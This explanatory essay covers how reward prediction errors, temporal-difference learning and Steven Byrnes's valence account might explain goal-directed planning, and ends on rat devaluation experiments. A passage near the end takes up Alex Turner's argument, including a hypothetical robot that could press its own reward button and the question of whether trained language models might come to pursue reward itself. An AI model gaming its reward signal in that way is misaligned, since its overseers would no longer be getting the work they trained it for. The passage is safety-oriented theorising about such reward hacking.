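# Can learning from reward prediction explain planning toward explicit goals?

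## Prediction errors, learned values and what counts as goal-directed

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal, a person or a program, learns to choose actions that bring reward. The field belongs partly to computer science and partly to psychology and neuroscience, and its best-known methods rely on prediction. An agent stores an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation, and these estimates together make up its value function. When the outcome is better or worse than expected, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened. The difference between the outcome and the original estimate is called the reward prediction error.

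After this kind of learning, the agent has a number for each situation that measures how good it is to be there. People clearly have something more, or at least something different. A person travelling to a wedding can name the destination, work out that catching the 9.40 train means leaving the house by nine, make finding the car keys the immediate task, and drop the whole plan on hearing that the wedding is off. No single number represents the wedding, the train or the keys. Perhaps adjusting numbers can somehow produce these abilities. If it can't, brains and programs that pursue goals also need other machinery, and it matters what that machinery is and how much of their behaviour depends on it.

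### The temporal-difference rule

The standard rule for learning values is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give a compact statement of it. The value of a moment, on their definition, is the reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

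V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent.

To check such a prediction directly, an agent would have to wait for every later reward to arrive, and remember in the meantime which of its earlier estimates to correct. The temporal-difference rule avoids the wait. Everything in the sum after the first term is just γ times the value of the next moment, so a correct set of values has to satisfy V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]. Where the stored estimates fail to satisfy this, the agent can measure the discrepancy one step later:

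error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In this formula, r is the reward that arrives on the step, V(now) and V(next) are the stored values of the situations the agent is leaving and entering, and γ is the discount factor as before. The agent then multiplies the error by the learning rate, another number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to V(now). Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call the use of V(next) a trick, in which the next prediction stands in for all the reward still to come. The rule assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation, not on how the agent got there.

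For example, a rat presses a lever that leads to a food tray, where it gets a pellet worth 10. The stored values of the lever and the tray both start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the tray has no value yet when the rat reaches it, so the error at the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the lever's value doesn't change. The pellet then arrives and the trial ends, so V(next) is 0 and the error at the tray is 10. The tray's value rises by half of that, to 5. On the second trial, the error at the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the lever's value rises to 2.25, although no food has ever appeared at the lever itself. The pellet is then worth 5 more than the tray's stored value, which rises to 7.5.

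| Trial | Error at the lever | Lever's value afterwards | Error at the tray | Tray's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The values settle at 10 for the tray and 9 for the lever (0.9 × 10). The errors are then zero, so learning stops. Value has spread backwards from the food to the act that leads to it.

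A well-known experiment supports the claim that animals stop learning when prediction errors vanish. Once rats have learned that a light predicts food, they learn nothing about a sound added to the light, even though food always follows the sound too. Schultz and colleagues attribute this effect, which psychologists call blocking, to the absence of a prediction error, since the light already fully predicts the food.

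### Actor and critic

The rule described so far predicts reward but does not choose actions. Many systems divide these two jobs between a critic and an actor. The critic is the value function, which learns to predict reward by this rule. The actor is the policy, which chooses an action based on the present situation. The same error signal trains both. It corrects the critic's estimate, and it makes the actor's latest action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

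After trial 2, for instance, the lever's value is 2.25 and the tray's is 7.5. A rat that presses the lever now gets an error of 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, and its tendency to press grows. If it wanders off to an empty corner with a value of 0, the error is −2.25 and its tendency to wander shrinks. Both corrections can happen before the rat gets any food. Schultz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a maze. A rat may not reach a dead end until many steps after a wrong turn, and by then it is hard to tell which turn was wrong. Computer scientists call this the temporal credit assignment problem. A critic that has learned the value of each junction can provide feedback at the junction, before the rat reaches the dead end.

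How far the brain is organised this way is less certain. Atallah, Lopez Paniagua and Rudy (2007) found that in rats the dorsal striatum, part of a structure deep in the forebrain, was responsible for performing a skill but not for learning it, while the ventral striatum took part in both. They proposed an "actor-director" arrangement, a variation on an actor-critic idea that they describe as widely debated.

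Neuroscientists took up the temporal-difference rule largely because of recordings from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release dopamine in the striatum and the frontal cortex. Schultz and colleagues reviewed experiments in which monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer produced one. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. A temporal-difference error follows the same pattern, since it is positive for an unpredicted reward, zero for a predicted one and negative when a predicted reward fails to come. Gershman (2017) credits the hypothesis that dopamine signals this error with explaining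 how dopamine responds to the probability, size and timing of reward, but also points to puzzles. For example, dopamine neurons respond in sensory preconditioning, a procedure in which animals first learn to link two neutral cues without any reward.

### Cached values and planning with a model

The bursts in those monkeys did not distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice, so the signal carries an amount of reward but not its type. Schultz and colleagues noted that an agent that learns from such a signal alone may learn to approach food when it is thirsty. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017) point out in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* that a value learned through reward prediction errors does not record which reward the agent got or what it needed at the time.

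This kind of learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns values or a policy from the rewards it experiences, without using knowledge of what leads to what. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call storing such values "caching", and they draw the lever task twice to show what caching leaves out. The first drawing is a tree in which pressing the lever leads to a state with food in the tray, and entering the tray from there leads to eating, whereas entering the tray first leads to nothing. The second has no branches, only a number beside each action, 1 for pressing first and 0 for going straight to the tray.

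In model-based control, the agent searches the tree from its present situation, checks what each outcome is worth to it now, and takes the best path. It also has to learn the tree, and it can do so from a different kind of prediction error, the state prediction error, which measures how surprising the new situation is, whatever reward it brings.

The difference between model-based and model-free control shows when a reward's worth changes. Suppose the rat has learned a value of 9 for the lever and 10 for the tray, and the pellets then become worthless to it. A model-based rat follows the path from lever to tray to pellet, finds a value of 0 at the end and has no reason to press. A purely model-free rat still values the lever at 9. Its first press produces no error at the lever, because the tray's stored value is still 10 and 0.9 × 10 is 9. The negative error occurs at the tray, whose value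 falls to 5. The lever's value begins to drop only on the second trial, to 6.75. Experimenters use such changes in worth to find out which kind of control an animal is relying on.

Better bookkeeping will not rescue the cached value, for a reason that Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, set out clearly. A cached value is a total, and the agent has not kept the parts. A driver who hears that a road on the way home is closed would need to find the share of the total that depended on that road and take it out, and the information for doing so does not exist. A purely model-free driver has to meet the barrier. (It is possible to store some of the parts separately, and the successor representation, which keeps predicted visits to future states apart from the rewards in those states, does exactly this.)

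Planning also has drawbacks. The tree grows quickly with every step, and Daw and colleagues stress that a deep search takes time and memory and accumulates mistakes, while a cached value can be retrieved quickly. So it makes sense that people appear to use both. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes someone driving home from work whose partner has asked for toilet paper. The habitual route is still an excellent way to get home, but to do the errand, the driver has to recall the new goal, suppress the habit and plan a route past the shop. Habits can also help planning. The same driver might check the traffic reports every evening out of habit and plan a better route as a result.

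### How a system learned, and what it does now

The distinction between model-free and model-based learning is not the same as the distinction between habits and goal-directed behavior. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on AI safety, considers whether the two can be equated. It begins with an example from Rohin Shah, who writes on AI safety, in which one tic-tac-toe player searches through possible continuations of the game and another looks up each move in a table. They play identically, but only the player that searches seems driven by a goal. A commenter replied that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that learned the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 by model-free methods, still look fairly goal-directed. Another commenter distinguished the abstractions that programmers use to build a system from what the finished system is.

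As that last remark suggests, people often confuse three questions in this subject. The first is how a system learned, meaning which signals changed its values or its policy and whether a model supplied any of them. The second is what its network computes between receiving an input and choosing an action. The third is whether its design includes a separate model, a component that takes a situation and an action and returns what follows.

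Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Dolan and Dayan describe a technique called DYNA, in which a model helps to train a model-free system. Such an agent has a separate model and learned with its help, but when it acts, it may only look up a number. The opposite combination is also possible. Kool and colleagues mention that cached values can sit in a look-up table or in a function approximator, a formula or network that computes a value from the features of a situation. A table can only return its entries. In a large network with many layers, the training rule fixes what the output should be but leaves open how the network computes it. If working out the consequences of actions helps to earn reward, model-free training could in principle produce a network that does this without any component that anyone had labelled a model. Researchers have to look inside a particular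 network or test it to find out whether it does.

Small approximators don't plan, but they can look purposeful. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature in an arena with a blue, a green and a red block, each holding a different amount of reward. The creature had three colour-sensitive units, each with a single adjustable weight. After training, its predicted reward rose when its gaze shifted towards the blue block and fell when its gaze shifted away, which was enough to identify the better directions to move in. The creature had only these three weights and no knowledge of what would happen when it reached the blue block, though an observer might credit it with the goal of getting there.

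### Two criteria for goal-directed action

Psychologists had met the same difficulty with rats, since a rat running to food looks purposeful whatever is going on in its head. In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine define goal-directed action by what it depends on. The agent must act on its knowledge of the contingency between the action and its outcome, and on the value it currently assigns to that outcome. Behaviour that fails these tests and is merely triggered by a familiar stimulus is habit.

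In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes the usual test of the first criterion. The experimenter starts delivering food when the rat has not pressed the lever, and increases these free deliveries until food is just as likely without a press as with one. Pressing then makes no difference, so a rat that understood what pressing was for should stop. However, the rat keeps receiving food throughout the test, so a model-free learner could also come to value waiting as highly as pressing, through ordinary prediction errors. The test of the second criterion avoids this problem because the experimenter changes the value of the outcome away from the lever, then watches the animal's choices without delivering any more of it.

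The two criteria for goal-directed behavior are distinct. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes an early experiment in which damage to rats' insular cortex impaired their sensitivity to an outcome's value but not their sensitivity to the action's effect. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* raises the possibility, in connection with psychiatric illness, that an agent has both pieces of knowledge but fails to combine them.

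In Dickinson and Balleine's account, goal-directed action also relies on learned values, which narrows the contrast with reward learning. An animal learns what an outcome is worth when it is hungry or thirsty by experiencing the outcome in that state; hunger or thirst does not set the value directly. These values are attached to outcomes rather than to actions and situations, as a model-free learner's are, so they can be combined with knowledge of how to get the outcomes.

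The criteria rule out some impressive behaviour. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* described a program that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no map and no memory of dead ends, but it can find its way through any simply connected maze, including new ones. The commenter thought the program was at least somewhat goal-directed, and saw goal-directedness as a matter of degree. By Dickinson and Balleine's standard, the program fails on two counts, because it doesn't represent what a turn leads to and would still go to the exit if the exit were no longer worth reaching.

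### What an account of goals has to explain

A rat meets both criteria if it presses a lever for food it currently wants, knowing that pressing brings the food. The wedding guest did much more. It is useful to distinguish six abilities, because a system can have some without the others and stored values can approximate some better than others.

- Looking ahead means forming possible sequences of actions and consequences before acting. A cached value anticipates reward, and people sometimes call the temporal-difference error forward-looking on that account. Dolan and Dayan nevertheless class model-free control as fundamentally retrospective. The 9 at the lever sums up past trials, and nothing in it stands for the steps to come.
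- An agent knows its goal when it represents an outcome as its aim and can use that representation to guide, report or revise what it does. Reporting and guiding can come apart. Balleine and his collaborators found that people with schizophrenia could describe what their actions led to, while their choices responded poorly when an outcome lost its worth.
- To adopt a subgoal is to pursue one outcome because it helps to reach another. The tray in the lever example looks like a subgoal, having picked up its value from the pellet. But if pellets began to arrive somewhere else, the tray would keep its 10 until enough disappointing visits had worn it down. A true subgoal lapses as soon as the agent sees that it no longer serves.
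- Revising a plan means changing the steps and keeping the aim, as the driver does on hearing about the closed road.
- Responding to changed worth is the ability that the second criterion picks out. When an outcome gains or loses value for the agent, its behaviour follows without a fresh round of trial and error.
- Taking up a new goal at once is what the driver does when asked for toilet paper. No reward has ever followed that detour, and a value function that experience has fitted to getting home has nothing to offer, unless the goal itself is one of its inputs.

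## Steven Byrnes's account of planning to get a slice of cake

A value function can respond to goals if goals are among its inputs. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the human brain meets that condition, because it learns values for thoughts as well as situations, and a thought can be about a goal. His example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, that he ate two years ago. It was so good that he has wanted another ever since, and he would make complicated plans to get one, such as dropping hints in blog posts when his birthday is near.

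Byrnes thinks this mechanism puts him "well on the way to explaining the full suite of behaviors" that go with human planning towards explicit goals. By these he means knowing that one has the goal, making a plan, taking steps only because they serve the plan, swapping a good plan for a better one, updating the plan when circumstances change, and pining for what one can't have. He first set out the account in 2021 and has revised it several times. He presents it as his current view, not as a consensus in neuroscience, and admits that he has no particularly rigorous model of the planning step.

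### The generator and the assessors

Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting systems, a picture that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of its wiring, and it produces innate reactions to things like pain, cold and food, but it has no concept of a cake or a birthday.

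The learning subsystem includes a thought generator, roughly the cortex, which produces the current thought. This thought may be a memory, a sight, a tune or a plan. The subsystem also includes thought assessors, perhaps hundreds of small predictors located mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each takes the current thought as input and predicts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as salivation or the release of the stress hormone cortisol.

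One assessor predicts a signal that Byrnes calls valence, which he defines in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) by its effect on thoughts. If someone thinks of opening the window and the valence is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and may lead to action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this with a bacterium that swims straight while conditions are improving and tumbles off in a new direction when they get worse.

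Valence differs from pleasure. A person who feels cold downstairs may climb the stairs to fetch a sweater. The climb isn't pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence. Valence also combines reward with predicted value. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits respond to the warmth and set the valence themselves, which Byrnes calls an override. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, there is no warmth for these circuits to respond to, so the steering subsystem uses the assessor's prediction instead, which keeps the person climbing.

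An override corrects the assessor's guess from just before it. Between overrides, each new guess corrects the previous one, much as V(next) corrects V(now) in temporal-difference learning. Unlike the textbook version, Byrnes's assessor predicts the next override, whenever it may come, rather than the discounted sum of all later rewards. He prefers this because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He doubts that the choice matters much to his overall account.

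### What one bite teaches

Long before Byrnes plans to get cake, the generator has been building a world model by predicting sensory input and learning from its errors. For example, a child who expects a ball to bounce and sees it land with a thud won't expect that ball to bounce again. These errors are about what happens, not how good it is. Over the years, learning from them produces a huge web of concepts, including "myself eating prinsesstårta". Every plan Byrnes could form is an arrangement of these concepts.

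Then Byrnes takes the first bite. Taste signals go both to the insula, a part of the cortex, where they become input to the world model, and to the medulla in the brainstem, where innate circuits respond with salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and strongly positive valence. The assessors had predicted a milder reaction, and the error corrects them. If someone had asked Byrnes beforehand, he would have sincerely said that the cake would be very good. He regards that intellectual expectation as separate from the assessors' visceral ones, which only signals from the steering subsystem can train.

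As a first approximation, Byrnes proposes that the brain gives the credit to whatever thought is active at the time. At the first bite, that thought includes "myself eating prinsesstårta", so that concept comes to predict high valence. The rule can credit the wrong thing, such as lucky underwear when someone wins a prize. It also depends on timing. If somebody punches a man in the back while he is thinking about last night's television, his attention has to move to the pain before the brain assigns credit, or he will come to dread the programme. Byrnes thinks this shift mostly happens in time. Once one concept predicts the reward well, the prediction error disappears and later candidates get no credit, as in blocking.

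Byrnes's new value is attached to a concept, which can become active in his kitchen a year later with no cake in sight, whereas the rat with the lever learned a value for a place it had to visit. Attaching value to concepts also speeds up learning. In the lever example, value moved back one step per trial. Byrnes considers the objection that a brain that learned this way, in steps of about a third of a second, would need some ten million holidays before it could plan one a month ahead. He answers that some concepts stay active for a long time. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first mouthful, so a single lunch can be enough to give the bus ride its value.

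### From idle musing to a decision

So far the account explains why Byrnes likes the thought of eating the cake. To explain why he plans to get it, he imagines a series of increasingly "real" thoughts that all contain the concept. The series runs from idle musing about prinsesstårta, to a hypothetical plan for getting some, to a decision to carry out the plan, to a forkful on its way to his mouth.

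He argues that the assessors learn the general shape of this series very early in life. The most real thoughts often come just before the thing itself, and less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. Temporal-difference learning picks up both patterns. Since a child wants many things, what the assessors learn doesn't have to be about any particular one. When something new turns out to be good, all the earlier thoughts in its series start to seem good at the same time, though less so the further they are from the real thing.

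As an invented example, suppose the bite is worth 10. Suppose also that, across everything Byrnes has ever wanted, a third of idle thoughts have led to a possible plan, half of possible plans have become workable, three-quarters of workable plans have led to a decision, and four-fifths of decisions have ended in getting the thing. If thoughts that lead nowhere count as 0 and later rewards aren't discounted, each thought's value is the next one's value multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

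| Thought | Chance of reaching the next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "That cake was lovely" | 1 in 3 | 1 |
| "Maybe I could have one for my birthday" | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| "The bakery on the corner takes orders, and I have the money" | 3 in 4 | 6 |
| "I'm going to phone them now" | 4 in 5 | 8 |
| The first mouthful | – | 10 |

The fractions come from years of experience with biscuits, toys and outings, and only the 10 comes from this cake. Every thought in the table therefore already has a value, even though Byrnes has never planned to get this cake before.

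Each move down the table raises the score, by 2, 3, 2 and 2 points. Slipping back from the workable plan to idle musing lowers it by 5. Switching to a bakery that is more likely to have the cake might raise a workable plan's score from 6 to 7 without moving it to another stage. Learning that the corner bakery has closed makes the workable plan only a possible one again, and its score falls from 6 to 3. The higher a thought's valence, the more likely it is to last rather than be replaced, so Byrnes should arrive at a good plan and then carry it out.

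Most of the support for this step is introspective. Byrnes asks readers to run through the same series of thoughts with a very salty cracker in place of the cake and feel how each thought makes them salivate more, or to imagine asking out a crush and feel their heart speed up. These exercises mainly test the assessors for salivation and heart rate. But Byrnes thinks that valence drives the long-range planning, and that most of these bodily predictions become active only in the last seconds before the bite. Feeling one's mouth water is therefore at best indirect evidence about valence.

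### Prediction errors, valence and what makes a thought "real"

In the 2021 version, the prediction error itself determined whether the brain kept a thought. If the brain expected more reward from a new thought than from the last one, the error was positive and it kept the new thought; it discarded thoughts that produced a negative error. Byrnes called this a ratchet. In the table, moving from the possible plan to the workable one gives an error of 3, so the brain keeps the workable plan.

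That version has a problem, which the table helps to show. Moving down the table produces a positive error only because so many thoughts lead nowhere. If someone's musing about cake always led to a workable plan, the musing would come to be worth 6 as well, and reaching the plan would produce no error. The ratchet would therefore stop working for the people who plan most reliably.

By July 2024, Byrnes had rewritten the account in terms of valence. He still thinks a rise in valence helps a new thought displace an old one, but in this version a thought can also last because its valence is high, even if it hasn't just risen. The well-organised person's plan keeps its valence of 6 and stays active long enough to lead to action. This makes the valence version stronger, but it doesn't explain why this person would stop musing, which has an equally high valence.

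The change brings a risk of circularity. Byrnes writes in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. On this view, if somebody does a thing they dread, something about it must have appealed to them, perhaps only the idea of getting it over with. This is harmless as a definition, but it means that nobody can test the theory by checking whether people act on thoughts of positive valence. The further claim that one signal in the brain has these properties and learns as he describes could be tested. Byrnes thinks his picture fits the known anatomy of the striatum, but he says that he has no conclusive evidence and has run the learning circuit only in his head, not in a simulation.

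The third revision concerns what makes one thought more real than another. In 2021, Byrnes suggested that it was roughly how well the thought matched the concept of eating the cake, or how probable the thought made it that he would eat it, though he told readers not to take the probabilities too literally. He revised this in January 2026 in response to an objection from a reader, Eli Tyre, and no longer takes a firm position. He still suspects that part of the answer is how strongly the concept is active, and he quotes David Hume and William James, who both thought that imagining something is fainter than perceiving it. But he now says that other indicators probably matter too, and that the assessors could learn to use whatever indicators neuroscientists eventually find.

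### Fantasies, distractions and worries

Tyre pointed out that how strongly a concept is activated doesn't always match how likely the outcome is. Vividly imagining a mouthful of prinsesstårta surely activates the concept of eating it more strongly than looking at a map to find a cash machine does. But Byrnes is much more likely to end up eating the cake if he goes to the cash machine to get money for the eggs and milk he needs to bake it. If valence depended on how strongly the concept was activated, he would stay at home and daydream about the cake instead of going out to get the money.

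Byrnes replied that people can tell their plans from their fantasies by introspection, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish the two. The valence assessor would learn early in life that this signal helps to predict good outcomes, and would assign a higher valence to a viable plan than to a fantasy of the same thing. Fantasies would still get some positive valence, because they sometimes lead to plans. They can also be rewarding in themselves, since people can set off reward signals just by thinking.

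This answers the objection, but it relies more on the world model. To recognise that the cash machine belongs to a viable plan, the brain has to represent a chain from cash to eggs to cake and judge that it would work. Prediction errors can teach the brain to prefer thoughts it recognises as part of a viable plan, but they don't explain how it recognises the right ones.

Another reader asked why trains of thought don't wander. If the brain simply favours pleasant thoughts, the reader argued, the thought of cake should give way to the thought of a nap, then of phoning a friend, and nobody should ever finish anything. Byrnes replied that a plan to eat the cake on one's plate beats idle thoughts of eating cake some day. Between a daydream about cake and one about snuggling under a weighted blanket, which wins depends on whether one is hungry or tired. A plan to get under the blanket right now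 may well beat a daydream about cake, which he thinks is true to life.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the blanket is worth 6 and the fractions are the same as before. A decision to lie down under it now scores 4.8, and an idle thought about it scores 0.6. The decision to lie down scores higher than musing about cake, at 1, but lower than the workable plan to order the cake, at 6. On this account, people should become harder to distract as a plan becomes more definite.

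The reader accepted the reply and added that the current thought is an input to the next one, which keeps thoughts on a topic. For longer interruptions, Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly stops the assessor from learning, so that the interrupted thought keeps its value and the person can return to it later. For example, an alarm might remind someone of an appointment a fifth of a second after they consider taking the square root of both sides in their maths homework. The thought of the appointment, good or bad, is no evidence about whether taking the square root would help.

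The opposite problem is to explain why people think about bad things at all. If the brain discards thoughts with negative valence, it should discard the thought of an unpaid bill. One commenter proposed that attention follows an estimate of how much further thinking would improve things, so people would keep thinking about a bad situation if planning could improve it. Byrnes appeals instead to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that keeps an itch or an anxiety in mind whatever its valence. The commenter's estimate would at least explain why people plan their way out of trouble. Involuntary attention explains why the worry stays, but the planning then has to come from a more appealing thought, such as having the bill paid.

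### From knowing the goal to pining for it

Byrnes mostly leaves readers to match the behaviours on his list to parts of the mechanism. The world model mostly explains how a person knows that they have the goal. A person can't like football without a concept of football, and they can't make plans for a pattern they have never conceived of. Byrnes adds in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that the generator receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict it, as it does sights and sounds. So Byrnes can notice that thoughts of prinsesstårta appeal to him and expect that they will tomorrow, which makes "I want that cake" something he knows about himself. A commenter on *Valence series 3 valence and beliefs* doubted that the brain needs this copy, since people can observe their own earlier thoughts. If the commenter is right, people find out what they want by noticing what they keep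 thinking about. The commenter also worried that a control signal might have unexpected effects if it were also an input.

In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes explains why people make plans at all by saying that an idea with positive valence naturally leads to brainstorming about how to make it happen. During this brainstorming, the generator produces further thoughts that fit the current one, and valence selects among them. Selection explains why a good plan survives once someone has thought of it, but not why the plan comes to mind.

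Steps that merely serve a plan get their appeal from its expected outcome. The person on the stairs is thinking "I'm getting a sweater" and not just "I'm walking upstairs", so the step and its expected result are parts of one thought and share its valence. Phoning the bakery works the same way. If Byrnes hears that the bakery has stopped making prinsesstårta, the call is no longer part of a thought about getting the cake, and it loses its appeal at once, as a true subgoal should. The rat's tray, by contrast, lost its value only through repeated disappointment. Byrnes's account also allows for that kind of value. After many successful orders, credit could attach to phoning the bakery itself, and some of that appeal would remain after the call stopped being useful.

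People find better plans by comparing thoughts one after another. Byrnes argues that nobody can fully think "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" at the same time, because each thought involves activity across much of the cortex and both would need the same neurons. A person thinks one, then the other, and keeps the second only if it scores higher. When one part of a plan seems good and another bad, the brain tries to replace the bad part, so Byrnes might keep the cake and the bakery and drop the long bus ride.

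People can update their plans because their world model limits what they can think. Nobody looking at an empty desk can believe they see a cat on it. Similarly, once Byrnes hears that the bakery has closed, he can no longer think "I'll collect the cake there on Friday" as a real plan. He doesn't have to go there first, because he is evaluating a thought, and the news has already changed that thought.

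Changes in what the cake is worth work differently. Suppose Byrnes feels sick today but has to order the cake for next week. One assessor predicts that the plan will lead to eating. The steering subsystem combines that prediction with the nausea and lowers the valence, so the idea of a huge cake becomes faintly disgusting even though he knows he'll enjoy it next week. He may order it anyway, perhaps because the separate thought of himself as someone sensible who looks ahead has its own valence. The rapid change comes from the innate circuits and the assessor for eating, while the cake's stored valence stays the same. Based on experiments with thirsty and salt-deprived rats, Byrnes believes that rodents can't use such extra assessors for outcomes more than a few seconds away. He believes that people can, to some extent.

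Pining takes the fewest mechanisms to explain. A person pines when the concept of a thing keeps its value but their world model contains no workable route to it, so musing scores 1 and nothing further down the table is available. Under the learning rule, musing that never leads anywhere should gradually lose its value, and Byrnes accepts that people may learn that some kinds of fantasy are a waste of time. If pining lasts for years, the most likely reason on his account is that the fantasy is itself rewarding.

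### How much of this is model-free

The valence assessor is a model-free learner, and the number it stores for the cake contains no information about bakeries, eggs or birthdays. But the thoughts it scores come from a learned model of the world and include predictions about what an action would lead to, so the brain is using model-based control when it chooses.

Byrnes calls this arrangement model-based reinforcement learning, in a minimal and literal sense. People have a model, since they know that jumping in the lake will make them wet. They also learn from reward and punishment, since a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. In his lunch example, reinforcement learning turns hunger, an innate drive, into an explicit desire to go to McDonald's, and search turns that desire into walking to the bus.

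Planning, on this account, needs both reward and a world model. Without reward, there would be nothing to plan for. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. He says its moves would be random for ever if its reward were always zero. Without the world model, the assessor could still score colours, smells and places, as it did in the simulated creature that turned towards the blue block, but it would never have a plan to score.

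Reward also has some influence on which plans people come up with, because the generator gradually learns to produce thoughts that have scored well. For example, a person can get into the habit of checking opening hours before setting out. But this learning can only favour thoughts that the world model is able to form, and the model gets its contents from predicting sensory input. Byrnes doesn't explain how the cortex builds and searches that model, partly because he would rather nobody worked out the details before AI safety research has made much more progress. His account therefore uses reward prediction to explain why people keep some plans and drop others, but it doesn't explain how the generator comes up with those plans.

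### Why he wants the cake and not the reward

Byrnes thinks that the reward signal from his first bite mostly made him want cake rather than the signal itself, because credit goes to whatever thought is active, and he was thinking about cake at the time. He uses cocaine as another example. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved, because he has never tried it and his assessors have had no prediction error to learn from. Reading about how the drug affects dopamine doesn't change the assessors. If he judged plans by the reward he expected from them, the idea would tempt him.

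Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a general version of this argument in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner describes someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the friends will be fun or that the shop is close by. Few of these thoughts are about reward. Turner then imagines a robot that someone rewards, by pressing a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it will judge the idea by its current values, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin, and it would also turn the robot into one that cares about buttons and picks up less rubbish.

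Turner wrote mainly about model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly, so some critics reply that his argument doesn't cover people, who plan with a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, reports that the writer known as gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner concedes the point for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise its predicted reward, but doubts that it holds for a system that searches ahead and scores the results with a learned value function. Whether reward is an agent's goal therefore depends on how the agent scores its candidate plans. If it predicts its own reward signal and picks the plan with the highest prediction, reward is its goal. Byrnes's assessors instead score plans by the concepts that past rewards have made attractive, so by default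 the goal is the cake.

Reward can still become one of those concepts. Turner has since acknowledged that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. People know what it is like to feel good, and when someone bites into a pizza while thinking how enjoyable it will be, some of the credit for the reward goes to the thought of enjoyment. Byrnes concludes that almost everyone wants to feel good to some degree, but almost always wants other things too. Turner guesses that most people would choose the enjoyment without the pizza over a pizza they wouldn't enjoy, unless they were very hungry.

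## Rats whose food, drink or salt changes in value

The idea of cake stops appealing to Byrnes as soon as he feels sick, although the cake's stored value hasn't changed. Psychologists have studied the same kind of change in rats for more than forty years by altering how much a food or drink is worth to them.

### Pressing for a food that has turned nasty

In the lever example, the lever's cached value stayed at 9 when the pellets became worthless. An experimenter can make them worthless by moving the rat to a different cage, giving it some pellets and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds, the rat refuses the pellets. If it were purely model-free, it would still press the lever as eagerly as before when returned to it.

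The experimenter tests the rat without delivering any food, a procedure called extinction, so that it can't relearn the lever's value from nauseating pellets. The lack of food will itself reduce pressing, so the experimenter also needs a control group of rats that are tested the same way but still like the lever's food.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another free, whether or not they pressed. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the other group to the free food. In extinction, when pressing no longer earned food, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the others. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within a session. Later tests, in which pressing earned food again,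 confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have known which food the lever brought, and a single number for the lever can't represent that information.

Long training can remove the effect. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Among rats that then came to dislike the food, those with 100 presses pressed less than rats that still liked it, while those with 500 pressed as often. Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the difference by uncertainty. A few trials are enough to learn what a lever leads to but not to estimate cached values well, so the brain relies on its model at first. After hundreds of trials the cached values are reliable, while planning still makes mistakes, so the brain relies on the cached values instead.

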